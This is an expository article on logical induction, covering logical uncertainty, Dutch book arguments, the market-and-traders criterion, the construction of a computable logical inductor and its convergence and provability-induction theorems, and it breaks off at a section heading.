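# Logical induction and the origin of its notion of time

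## Uncertainty about what follows from known facts

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them day by day. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, introduced the theory. It deals with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth or falsity already follows from what one knows, but which one has not worked out. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty, though people have it whenever they wonder whether a conjecture is true or what a long calculation will yield.

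### A coin and a digit of pi

Suppose a computer sends a 0 or a 1 down an output wire, and an observer knows exactly which program it runs. Garrabrant and colleagues give two reasons the observer might still not know the output. The program might report the result of a coin toss the observer did not see, or it might compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, which the observer has never worked out.

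Finding out how the coin landed requires looking at it, but a digit of pi can be found by calculation alone. The English schoolmaster William Shanks calculated pi to 607 decimal places for a book that he sent to the printer in 1853, as Samora (2026) recounts in *The Afterlife of Pi*. A 2013 computation by Yee and Kondo, reported in *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi*, took about 94 days to reach 12.1 trillion digits. The 87,653rd digit is therefore easy to find today, but nobody has the computing resources to find the 10<sup>100</sup>th in a reasonable time, as Yuan (2016) points out at the start of *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*.

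Most people would give each of the ten possible values of that digit a probability of about 1/10. Although the digit is not random, 1/10 seems a sensible answer, while 99% for a 7 does not. Mathematicians make more precise guesses of the same sort. In Yuan's example, if nobody has yet tested a large number N for divisors, a reasonable probability that it is prime is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N. For a number near 10<sup>100</sup>, that is roughly 1 in 230.

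### Sentences, theories and proofs

To reason about such claims exactly, logicians write them in a formal language, which has a fixed set of symbols and strict rules of grammar. A formal sentence is a grammatical string of symbols that makes a definite claim, such as "1 + 1 = 2" or "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A theory starts from axioms, which are sentences accepted without proof. The standard theory of the whole numbers is Peano arithmetic. Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication, and they include the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then all numbers have it. Peano arithmetic can express claims about what a given computer program will output, and so claims about the digits of pi.

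A proof is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or derived from earlier sentences by a rule of inference. Garrabrant and colleagues need only one rule, modus ponens, which derives B from A and "if A then B". A sentence that has a proof is a theorem. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, to call a sentence provable in Peano arithmetic is to claim that a finite proof ending in that sentence exists. Nobody needs to have found the proof.

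Some sentences have neither a proof nor a disproof in a given theory, and logicians call them undecidable in that theory. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove the sentence expressing its own consistency. If its axioms are true of the whole numbers, it cannot disprove that sentence either. Claims about individual digits of pi, by contrast, are decidable, because a long enough calculation settles each one and can be written out as a proof.

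### Why probability theory requires omniscience

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, states the axioms of probability in their usual form. No probability is negative, every logical truth has probability 1, and when two statements exclude each other, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. A simple law follows. A statement B can hold together with A or without A, so

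$$P(B) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(B \text{ and not } A).$$

If A implies B, then "A and B" is equivalent to A, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B). Someone whose beliefs follow the rules of probability therefore cannot be more confident in a statement than in anything that follows from it.

Let A be the conjunction of the axioms of arithmetic used in some proof, and let B be the theorem proved. Anyone who is certain of the axioms has P(A) = 1, and so must have P(B) = 1, whether or not anyone has noticed that A implies B. Every theorem therefore gets probability 1 at once, including theorems whose shortest proofs would fill a library, and every sentence that the axioms refute gets probability 0. For the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi, one of the ten candidates must have probability 1 and the other nine must have 0. The even split that seemed sensible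 breaks the law, and correcting it requires knowing the digit.

Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of it back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, does not help. It multiplies the old probability of B by P(E given B)/P(E), where E is the evidence. If B already has probability 1, that ratio is 1 for any E, so the probability does not change, even when E is the discovery of a proof after years of work.

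The laws of probability allow a reasoner who is certain of the axioms to be unsure only of sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Yuan explains this with a theorem that he believes is due to the logician Haim Gaifman. An assignment of probabilities that obeys the laws and gives the axioms probability 1 corresponds to uncertainty about which "model" of the axioms is the true one, a model being any structure in which all the axioms hold. Theorems hold in every model, so they get probability 1. Undecidable sentences hold in some models and fail in others, so they can get any probability between 0 and 1. The reasoner therefore can't be unsure of a digit whose value can be proved.

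Real mathematicians are not certain of everything that follows from their axioms, and it is hard to think that they should be. Dogramaci asks whether it was irrational to be less than certain of Fermat's last theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it, and adds that the first proof Wiles presented in public contained an error. Garrabrant and colleagues began their 2016 paper with the Riemann hypothesis, then open, as a conjecture with "quite a bit of evidence" behind it. Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, has since proved it in 17 million lines that computers can check (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). By the law above, anyone certain of the axioms behind that proof should have been certain of the hypothesis all along.

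A much humbler case makes the same trouble. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, imagines a first-year student who has to determine the status of the formula

$$((p \to q) \to p) \to p,$$

where the arrow means "if ... then". The student draws up a truth table, with one row for each of the four ways in which p and q can be true or false, and finds that the formula comes out true in the first row, then in the next, and so on to the last. It seems quite right for the student to start out unsure and grow more confident with each row. Probability theory requires certainty before the pencil touches the paper.

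Some philosophers accept the requirement as a standard for an ideally rational person. Dogramaci reports an argument for this standard from David Christensen, in which Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger and that she is near one, but not that she is in danger. This is plainly a failure of reason, and Christensen argues that removing all such failures leads, in the limit, to omniscience. Dogramaci replies that Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger and could reach the conclusion in one easy step, whereas no norm of rationality tells people to produce every possible proof. The reply seems right about Kelly. But this report does not need to settle the dispute, because even a correct ideal of omniscience doesn't help someone who has not worked out the digit decide what to say about it now.

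### Bets that lose for certain

The main argument for obeying the laws of probability is about betting and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It treats a degree of belief as a price. In Pettigrew's example, someone who is 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow should be willing to pay any amount below $7 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept individually at their own prices, but that together lose them money whatever happens.

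The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who believes a statement S to degree 0.51 and its negation also to degree 0.51. A bookmaker sells this person a $1 ticket on S for 51 cents and a $1 ticket on not-S for another 51 cents. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer spends $1.02 to receive $1 and loses 2 cents whether S is true or false. De Finetti proved that prices which break the laws of probability always expose a person to some set of bets that guarantees a loss. This is the basis for the argument that a person's beliefs ought to obey those laws.

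The same method works against anyone who is unsure of a theorem. Suppose the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi is a 7, and somebody gives this a probability of 10%. That person considers 10 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and so should be as willing to sell the ticket as to buy it. If a bookmaker buys the ticket at that price, the seller's loss of 90 cents is mathematically certain, because the digit could not have been anything else.

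In the example with S, the bookmaker only had to add two prices and needed to know nothing about S. Adding prices doesn't help against an even split over ten digits, because ten tickets at 10 cents each cost exactly $1 and exactly one of them pays $1. To win for certain, the bookmaker has to know the digit; otherwise the bookmaker can't tell which tickets to buy and which to sell. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that de Finetti's kind of book requires only that the bookmaker know some logical fact that the reasoner does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt about what counts as a "sure" loss. If somebody has to be able to foresee the loss, doubting an unproved theorem need not lead to one. The encyclopedia also notes that a person with no idea of a statement's logical status might more reasonably give it a probability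 of 0.5 than be fully confident in it.

This suggests keeping the argument but dropping the omniscience, by counting only the books that a bookmaker could find with a limited amount of computing. The usual limit is polynomial time. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on a problem of size n never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n, such as n<sup>2</sup> or 5n<sup>3</sup>. The student's truth-table method does not run in polynomial time, because a table for n letters has 2<sup>n</sup> rows. At n = 100 that is about 10<sup>30</sup> rows, while n<sup>3</sup> is only a million. Logical induction uses a limit of this kind. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices and requires that no polynomial-time betting strategy can make unlimited profit at limited risk.

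### What a theory of logical uncertainty should deliver

Since Ian Hacking in 1967, writers have proposed giving up logical omniscience by suspending the law P(A) ≤ P(B) until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof is found, which is the hard part. For good reasoning about logical facts, they collected from the literature seventeen requirements, several of which are decades old.

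Many of these concern estimates made before a proof is available. If there is no quick way to guess distant digits of pi, a good reasoner should give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one is a 7. About 30% of the statements to which it gives 30% should turn out to be true. Its probabilities should also reflect the connections it can see between statements it cannot yet prove or disprove. For example, a program's output on the input 7 cannot be both 0 and 1, so even before anyone runs it, the probabilities of those two outputs should add up to at most 1. A reasoner that gave 100% to both until the program finished would reason poorly, even if it then corrected itself at once.

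Thinking longer should also make the beliefs better. No computable method (one that a computer program could carry out given enough time) can sort all sentences into theorems and non-theorems, even in pure logic, so a logically uncertain reasoner never finishes. But its beliefs can be required to approach a consistent state as it goes on thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can approach full consistency and also meet another natural requirement in general, which is that confidence in a law of the form "every number has such-and-such a property" should approach certainty as the reasoner checks more and more numbers without finding an exception. Their own method gives up this second requirement.

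Finally, the reasoner should have sensible beliefs about itself. If a program produces the probabilities, then "this program gives that sentence a probability above one half" is a claim about a computation, and so a sentence of arithmetic. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, ask that a reasoner know when it knows something, and that it expect its later beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than its present ones. Gödel's work gives reason for caution, because strong forms of self-trust are impossible for systems that deal only in proofs.

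All of this assumes a before and an after. The reasoner makes an estimate before the proof turns up, thinks for longer, and trusts its later self over its present one. With the coin, the order comes from the physical world, where the toss happens and somebody looks at the result at a certain hour. But the digit of pi has no date, and neither does the proof that it is a 7. Logical induction supplies the missing order by numbering the reasoner's successive states of belief 1, 2, 3 and so on, and calling the numbers days. These are not calendar days, and Scott Garrabrant, the theory's lead author, later objected that the theory assumes this notion of time without explaining it. This raises the question of what the days are and whether something else could explain them.

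## How the logical induction criterion is defined and met

On each numbered day, the reasoner in logical induction posts a price for every sentence of a formal language. Levine compares the sentences to stocks, whose prices change as a slow source of proofs reveals more theorems. Betting strategies, called traders, buy and sell at the posted prices. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can make unlimited profit at limited risk. Stating this exactly requires several definitions, and showing that a computer program can meet the criterion requires a way to set prices against every efficient trader at once.

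### Theorems, prices and orders

The theorems come from a deductive process, which Garrabrant and colleagues define as a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D<sub>1</sub>, D<sub>2</sub>, D<sub>3</sub> and so on, each containing the one before. In their standard example, D<sub>n</sub> contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. They also suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. The process can find its theorems in any way, as long as everything the theory proves eventually follows from the sets by propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then".

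A market is a computable sequence of price lists P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub>, P<sub>3</sub> and so on, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1 for a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. As in the betting argument for the laws of probability, the price represents the reasoner's probability for the sentence that day, and the reasoner must buy or sell as many shares as the traders order at that price.

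Garrabrant and colleagues imagine the reasoner filling in a large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a new column each day. The entries written so far record what the reasoner already believes, as distinct from what it could still work out.

A trader supplies one trading strategy for each day. The strategy lists some sentences and gives a formula for the number of shares to buy in each, with a negative number meaning a sale. The formula can combine fixed numbers and any prices up to and including that day's by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values and a restricted form of division. The trader therefore supplies a rule that turns prices into an order, rather than a fixed order, and the algorithm described below takes this rule into account when setting its prices.

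Suppose that at the day's prices the rule says to buy 3 shares of A at 40 cents and sell 2 shares of B at 30 cents. The trader pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, so it ends the day with 3 shares of A, a debt of 2 shares of B and 60 cents less cash. It need not have owned any shares of B beforehand. If B is true, it owes $1 for each share it sold. In general, if the trader orders ξ<sub>i</sub> shares of the sentence φ<sub>i</sub>, the day's order is

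$$T_n = \sum_i \xi_i \,\bigl(\phi_i - P_n(\phi_i)\bigr),$$

where the bracket is the worth of one share minus its price. At the day's own prices every order has a value of zero. A trader profits only if later theorems or later prices favour what it holds.

Traders can trade on sentences without interpreting them. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that compares the price of a sentence A with the price of "not not A". It buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in a quantity equal to the difference. If the prices are 50 and 60 cents, it buys a tenth of a share at 50 and sells a tenth at 60. The payouts cancel whether A is true or false, and the trader keeps one cent.

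A trader is efficiently computable if some program, given the day number n, outputs that day's strategy in time polynomial in n. This time limit grows with n, so a trader can do longer analyses on later days.

### Plausible worlds and exploitation

On any given day many shares have not paid out, and some never will, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every world that is plausible given the theorems proved so far. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D<sub>n</sub> true and treats the logical connectives correctly, for example by making "A and B" true exactly when A and B are both true.

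This is a weak requirement. A plausible world can make both "the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi is a 7" and "the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi is a 3" true until the deductive process outputs theorems that rule out the combination, because the contradiction depends on the meaning of the sentences rather than on their logical connectives. The advantage is that a computer can check plausibility for any finite collection of sentences with a truth table, whereas no algorithm can check in general whether a world respects everything the axioms imply. If one numbers the basic sentences, the deductive process amounts to a stream of constraints such as "92305 or 19666 is true" and "8517 is false".

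For each day n and each world W that is plausible on that day, one can now add up all the trader's orders so far, count each share as $1 or nothing according to W, and include the cash spent and received. This gives a set of possible values for the trader's net gain, taken over all days:

$$\left\{\, W\Bigl(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Bigr) \;:\; n \ge 1 \text{ and } W \text{ is plausible on day } n \right\}.$$

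The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound.

The lower bound excludes profits that depend on ever larger risks. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a trader that buys 10 shares when the price is low and sells them when it is high, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. It makes money in every round. But before each sale, its shares are worthless in some plausible world, so its possible loss grows without limit and it does not count as exploiting the market. A more careful version that never holds more than one share does exploit the market.

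The upper bound concerns plausible worlds, so a trader can exploit a market without ever holding a share that pays out. Suppose a theory proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B, and a trader spends $5 on 10 shares of A at 20 cents each and 10 shares of B at 30 cents each. Once the deductive process outputs "A or B", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the market keeps offering the same prices, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

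A market meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor over that process. A market can meet the criterion despite any finite loss, so the criterion constrains how prices behave in the long run but not on any particular day. In their 2017 summary, Garrabrant and colleagues call the choice of polynomial time "not crucial to the definition". A stricter limit on the traders, such as n<sup>2</sup> steps, would give a weaker criterion that faster algorithms could meet. However, the same number n counts the sets of theorems, the price lists and the orders, and also limits the traders' computing time. A later section examines this shared role.

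### A trader that outpaces the proofs

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a program that takes longer on larger inputs and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the theory has no general proof of this. Let sentence n be the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Each sentence is quick to write down and is a theorem, because running the program on that input proves it, but the proof may be very long.

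Suppose that the deductive process settles sentence n on day n<sup>2</sup>, and that the market always prices sentence n at 30 cents on day n. A trader buys one share in the current day's sentence, waits until that sentence appears among the theorems, and then buys a share in the following day's sentence. If it starts on day 2, its possible net gain changes as follows.

| Day | Event | Lowest plausible gain | Highest plausible gain |
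|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Buys a share in sentence 2 | −$0.30 | $0.70 |
| 4 | Sentence 2 appears | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 5 | Buys a share in sentence 5 | $0.40 | $1.40 |
| 25 | Sentence 5 appears | $1.40 | $1.40 |
| 26 | Buys a share in sentence 26 | $1.10 | $2.10 |
| 676 | Sentence 26 appears | $2.10 | $2.10 |
| 677 | Buys a share in sentence 677 | $1.80 | $2.80 |
| 458,329 | Sentence 677 appears | $2.80 | $2.80 |

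The trader never risks more than 30 cents at a time, and it gains 70 cents from every completed purchase. The waits become enormous, but there are infinitely many days, so the trader exploits the market because its gain grows without limit while it is never down more than 30 cents. A logical inductor therefore can't keep selling these sentences at 30 cents, and has to raise the price on day n, long before the proof appears on day n<sup>2</sup>. A constant price of 99 cents could also be exploited, since a trader could risk 99 cents at a time and gain one cent on each purchase. The next section gives the general theorem that follows from this.

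The trader has to find out when its share has paid out, but it has only polynomial time, and working out whether the theorems so far settle a sentence may take longer than that. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore give each check at most n steps on day n. If no check finishes, the trader treats the share as still outstanding. The limit grows every day, so some check eventually finishes, and the trader loses no money from the delay.

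### Why orders must change smoothly with prices

The definition of a trader allows only continuous formulas, so a small enough change in prices never makes a trader's order change abruptly. Without this restriction, no market could meet the criterion. For example, a trader could then buy one share of a sentence if its price is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. For each day n, let X<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". Arithmetic can express such self-referential sentences, and it can settle each one because the market's prices are computable.

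If the price of X<sub>n</sub> is 40 cents, the sentence is true, and the trader has paid 40 cents for a share worth $1. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false, and the trader has received 60 cents for a share it will never have to pay out on. The trader makes at least 50 cents at every possible price. It also limits its risk to 50 cents by waiting for each sentence to be settled before trading in another, so it would exploit every market.

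A continuous trader can come close to this strategy without copying it. If p is the price in dollars, it might order

$$q(p) = \max\left(-1,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{0.50 - p}{0.01}\right)\right)$$

shares. It buys a full share at any price up to 49 cents and sells a full share from 51 cents upward. In between, the order shrinks steadily and passes through zero at exactly 50 cents. If the market posts that price, X<sub>n</sub> is false, but the trader holds nothing and gains nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as giving traders access to prices with only finite precision. The trader that bought theorems at 30 cents needs the same treatment. It could buy a full share at prices up to 30 cents, a smaller part of a share between 30 and 35, and nothing above that.

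### Prices that defeat one trader

A trader submits its formula before the market posts its prices, so the market can calculate how the trader will respond to any prices it might choose. The choice is easy when there is only one sentence to price. Let S(p) be the number of shares the trader orders at price p. If S(p) is zero at some price, the market posts that price and no trade takes place. If S(p) is never zero, then because S is continuous, it must be positive at every price or negative at every price. The market posts $1, the most a share can be worth, if the trader always buys, and $0 if it always sells. In all these cases, the trader can't gain, whether the sentence is true or false.

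This argument is about a decade older than logical induction. *Defensive forecasting* presents it as a theorem about a game with three players. In each round, Skeptic announces a continuous betting rule, Forecaster replies with a probability, and Reality reveals whether the event happened. Forecaster can keep Skeptic's capital from ever growing, whatever Reality does. *Predictions as statements and decisions* connects the method to a lemma of Levin's, which, for any given test of randomness, yields forecasts that are ideal by that test. It also notes that Forecaster needs to know Skeptic's rule only for the current round.

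*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the result to forecasts with many components, which is closer to the problem of pricing many sentences at once. A more general game in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) has a winning condition much like the logical induction criterion. Skeptic may never go into debt, and Forecaster wins if Skeptic's capital stays bounded. The main difference is when bets are settled. In these games Reality announces the outcome at the end of each round, while a share in a mathematical sentence may stay unsettled for any number of days, or forever.

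Garrabrant and colleagues price many sentences together with a fixed-point theorem. They start from any trial list of prices V for the sentences in the trader's formula and adjust each one by the rule

$$\text{new price of } \phi = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\phi) + T(V)[\phi])\bigr),$$

where T(V)[φ] is the number of shares of φ that the trader would order at the trial prices. The rule raises the price of whatever the trader wants to buy, lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, and keeps every price between 0 and 1. It adds a number of shares to a number of dollars, which Garrabrant and colleagues admit is odd, "but it does the trick".

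If the formula mentions k sentences, the possible price lists form a k-dimensional cube, and the rule maps each point to a point within the cube. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one point unmoved. At such a point, the trader buys a sentence only if its price is already $1, since otherwise the rule would raise it, and likewise sells a sentence only if its price is already zero. The trader therefore gains nothing in any world, as with a single sentence.

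Brouwer's theorem guarantees that these prices exist but gives no method of finding them, and they may not be rational numbers, which a program can write down exactly. The algorithm instead searches through all lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader's gain from day n's order is at most 1/2<sup>n</sup> dollars in every world. The search must succeed because the gain varies continuously with the prices and there are rational lists arbitrarily close to the fixed point. Checking each list takes finite time because only the k sentences in the formula matter. Over all days, the trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar.

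### One trader that stands for all of them

A logical inductor's prices must not be exploitable by any efficient trader, and there are infinitely many efficient traders. Garrabrant and colleagues combine them into a single trader, called the trading firm, and then set prices that the firm cannot exploit.

"Logical Induction" first lists the efficient traders. No general method can tell whether a given program always finishes in polynomial time, so the paper pairs every program with every polynomial and stops the program after the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and no others.

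Simply adding up all the orders would not work, because the losses of a foolish trader could cancel the gains of a clever one. Each trader therefore gets a budget of b dollars. Before it trades on day n, the algorithm works out, for every plausible world W, how much the new order would lose in W (call this L<sub>W</sub>) and what the earlier orders are worth in W (call this V<sub>W</sub>, which may be negative). It then multiplies the order by

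$$\min_{W} \ \frac{1}{\max\left(1,\ \dfrac{L_W}{b + V_W}\right)}.$$

Suppose a trader has a budget of $2 and its earlier orders have lost $1.50 in some plausible world, leaving it 50 cents there. If its new order would lose $1 in that world, the algorithm carries out at most half the order. If the trader's original orders would at any point have lost the whole budget in some plausible world, the algorithm stops its trading for good. A trader whose orders would never lose the whole budget in any plausible world trades exactly as before.

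Theorems affect the algorithm only through the traders' budgets and whatever the traders compute for themselves. The search for prices considers every assignment of true and false, plausible or not. When a new theorem rules out the worlds in which a trader has lost money, that trader can spend more on its next order, so successful traders gain influence over the prices.

Nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader will need to risk, so the firm runs every trader with every whole-number budget. It carries out a fraction 1/2<sup>k+b</sup> of the orders of trader number k with a budget of b dollars, and includes that trader from day k on. If all of them lose everything, the firm loses

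$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} \frac{b}{2^{k+b}} \;=\; 1 \times 2 \;=\; 2$$

dollars. On any one day the calculation is finite, since only the first n traders have joined and budgets above a certain size no longer restrict anything.

Each day the firm combines its traders' formulas into one, and the algorithm posts prices at which this combined formula gains almost nothing. Suppose some efficient trader exploited the market. Its possible losses would be limited, so some budget b would never restrict it. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of the trader's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on everything else, so the firm's possible gains would also be unlimited. But the price search keeps the firm's possible gains below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market. This proves that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

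The same figures limit what any one trader can win. The firm's gain is less than $1 and is at least the trader's gain divided by 2<sup>k+b</sup>, minus $2, so the trader's gain must be less than 3 × 2<sup>k+b</sup> dollars. If the trader that buys theorems at 30 cents were tenth on the list, a budget of $1 would be enough for it, and it would win less than $6,144. It gains 70 cents on each theorem, so the market could make the same mistake at most 8,777 times. If the trader were hundredth on the list, the limit would be about 10<sup>31</sup> dollars. The limit is finite for every trader, but the algorithm may take extremely long to correct an error that only traders far down the list can detect.

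### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues give no definite running time for the algorithm, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. The algorithm is certainly very slow. Checking one list of prices for k sentences may require going through a truth table with 2<sup>k</sup> rows, and the number of candidate lists has no useful limit. Each day, the permitted gain also halves and the firm takes on another trader. Since traders with running times bounded by polynomials of every degree eventually join, no single polynomial limits the algorithm's work per day. The amount of computing therefore varies from one day to another.

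A faster program could still be a logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time spent on each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to settle. But they also prove a limit on every logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations. No program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin, such as one cent, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1.

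To see why, suppose there were such a rule. One could then test whether a sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof. The second looks for a margin and a day, later than the one the rule names, on which the price is still short of $1 by at least that margin. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it is not, a logical inductor's price for it settles strictly below $1, so only the second succeeds. Since one search always succeeds, this would be a computable way to sort theorems from non-theorems, and no such way exists.

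Garrabrant and colleagues do not offer the algorithm for practical use. They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that weighs every computable hypothesis about a series of observations. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, but its basic idea of consulting many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is common in statistics and machine learning.

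### Other logical inductors

Under the criterion, any procedure that produces inexploitable prices is a logical inductor, even if it does not simulate traders. However, one can always describe such prices as those of a market of traders with limited budgets.

The argument adds one more participant to the efficient traders, each of which has a budget. This participant takes the opposite side of every order the traders place at the given prices, so that purchases and sales balance. With an unlimited budget it could do this at any prices. With a finite budget the prices matter, because the extra participant loses exactly what the others gain. If no trader can exploit the prices, each trader's possible gain has an upper limit. One can then scale the traders down until their possible gains have a finite total, and a budget larger than this total lets the extra participant trade forever. If some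 trader does exploit the prices, the extra participant's possible losses have no limit, and no finite budget is enough.

The construction explains how a market could sustain a logical inductor's prices, but not how it would find them. Someone who already has the prices constructs the extra participant to fit them, and a participant that opposes every order at every price would balance the market at any other prices too. But the construction applies to every logical inductor, including those whose programs contain no traders.

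## What a logical inductor is guaranteed to do

The logical induction criterion requires only that no efficient trader can make unlimited profit at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues derive dozens of theorems from this condition. The theorems hold for every logical inductor over a consistent theory, whatever program produces its prices. Most of the proofs work by assuming that the prices lack some desirable property, then describing an efficient trader that would exploit them. The criterion rules out such exploitation, so the prices must have the property.

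### Every price settles down

The convergence theorem says that the price of every sentence φ approaches a limit,

$$P_\infty(\phi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\phi).$$

Suppose the price of some sentence never settled. Then it would be below some fixed level, say 40 cents, on infinitely many days and above a higher one, say 60 cents, on infinitely many others. A trader could buy one share when the price was below 40 cents, sell it when the price was next above 60, and repeat. It would gain more than 20 cents each time and never risk more than 40. Because the swings would never end, its profit would have no limit.

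This trader does not have to predict when the price will turn. It needs the right pair of prices built in, but some efficient trader exists for every pair of fractions, and the criterion rules out unlimited profit for every one of these traders.

Orders must change smoothly with prices, so the full proof uses a more gradual trader. As the price falls from 45 to 40 cents, this trader buys a growing part of whatever it lacks of one full share. As the price rises from 55 to 60, it sells a growing part of what it holds. It therefore always holds between zero and one share, buys at least 5 cents below 50 and sells at least 5 cents above 50. If V is the total number of shares it has bought and sold so far, its cash in dollars is at least

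$$0.05\,V - 0.50.$$

The trader's shares can't have a negative value, so its net gain is at least this much in every plausible world. Because the swings never end, the trader fills and empties its holding infinitely often, so V grows without limit and the trader exploits the market.

### The limiting prices obey the laws of probability

The limiting prices of a logical inductor form a consistent set of probabilities, because they meet three conditions that Gaifman proved sufficient in 1964. Every sentence that the theory proves gets 1, every sentence that it refutes gets 0, and if it proves that A and B are not both true, "A or B" gets the sum of the prices of A and B.

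If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait until the theorem had appeared and its price was close to 90 cents, then buy one share every day. Each share would be worth $1 in every plausible world from the moment of purchase, so the trader would gain about 10 cents a day.

For the third condition, suppose A settled at 30 cents, B at 40 and "A or B" at only 60. Once the deductive process had ruled out A and B both being true, a trader could sell one share each of A and B for 70 cents in total and buy a share of "A or B" for 60. If either sentence is true, the trader owes $1 and receives $1; otherwise it owes and receives nothing. The trader keeps 10 cents in both cases and can repeat the trade the next day.

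A logical inductor therefore becomes logically omniscient in the limit, whereas probability theory requires omniscience from the start. This alone is not much of an achievement. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a program could also be right about every theorem eventually by giving every sentence probability 0, searching through all proofs, and switching each theorem to 1 when it found a proof.

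A logical inductor differs from the simple program on undecidable sentences, which the program leaves at 0 forever. A sentence's limiting price is above zero if the theory does not refute it, and below $1 if the theory does not prove it. To see why, suppose the price of a sentence that the theory never refutes sank towards zero. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25, another below 12.5 and so on. It would spend less than $1 in total but accumulate an unlimited number of shares. Every day, some plausible world would make the sentence true and value each share at $1, so the trader's possible gain would have no upper limit.

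For a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" settles strictly between $0 and $1. Yet for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1. A logical inductor can thus become nearly certain of each finite claim in a series while staying unsure of the general law, so it fails the requirement about general laws that its designers gave up.

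### Theorems get high prices before their proofs appear

The trader that bought theorems at 30 cents illustrates a general result, which Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction. Let φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub> and so on be theorems, and suppose some program can write down φ<sub>n</sub> in time polynomial in n. Then

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\phi_n) = 1.$$

For any margin, such as one cent, there is a day after which the market always prices that day's theorem within that margin of $1. For a list of sentences that the theory refutes, the prices approach zero in the same way. This guarantee holds even if the proof that settles φ<sub>n</sub> appears on day n<sup>2</sup>, on day 2<sup>n</sup> or far later, as long as the sentences themselves can be written down quickly. "In time" here means by day n for sentence n, a standard that the next section examines.

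The paper compares this to how the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy worked together. Ramanujan produced formulas, often without rigorous proofs, and Hardy tried to verify them. After enough of the formulas turned out to be right, Hardy could reasonably trust a new one that he could not prove.

The result also covers programs that take a very long time to finish. If an efficient procedure lists programs that all eventually halt, the price of "program n halts" on day n approaches $1 as n grows, long before anyone could run the programs to the end. This does not contradict Alan Turing's proof that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program halts, because the theorem applies only to lists on which every program halts and provides no test for an individual program.

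The prices also come to reflect relations among sentences that nobody can yet prove or disprove. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. For input n, exactly one of those outputs is correct, so the three prices on day n have to approach a total of $1. If the total kept falling to 80 cents, a trader could buy one share of each and collect $1 once the program's output was proved, without knowing in advance which share would pay.

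### Digits of pi and other unpredictable lists

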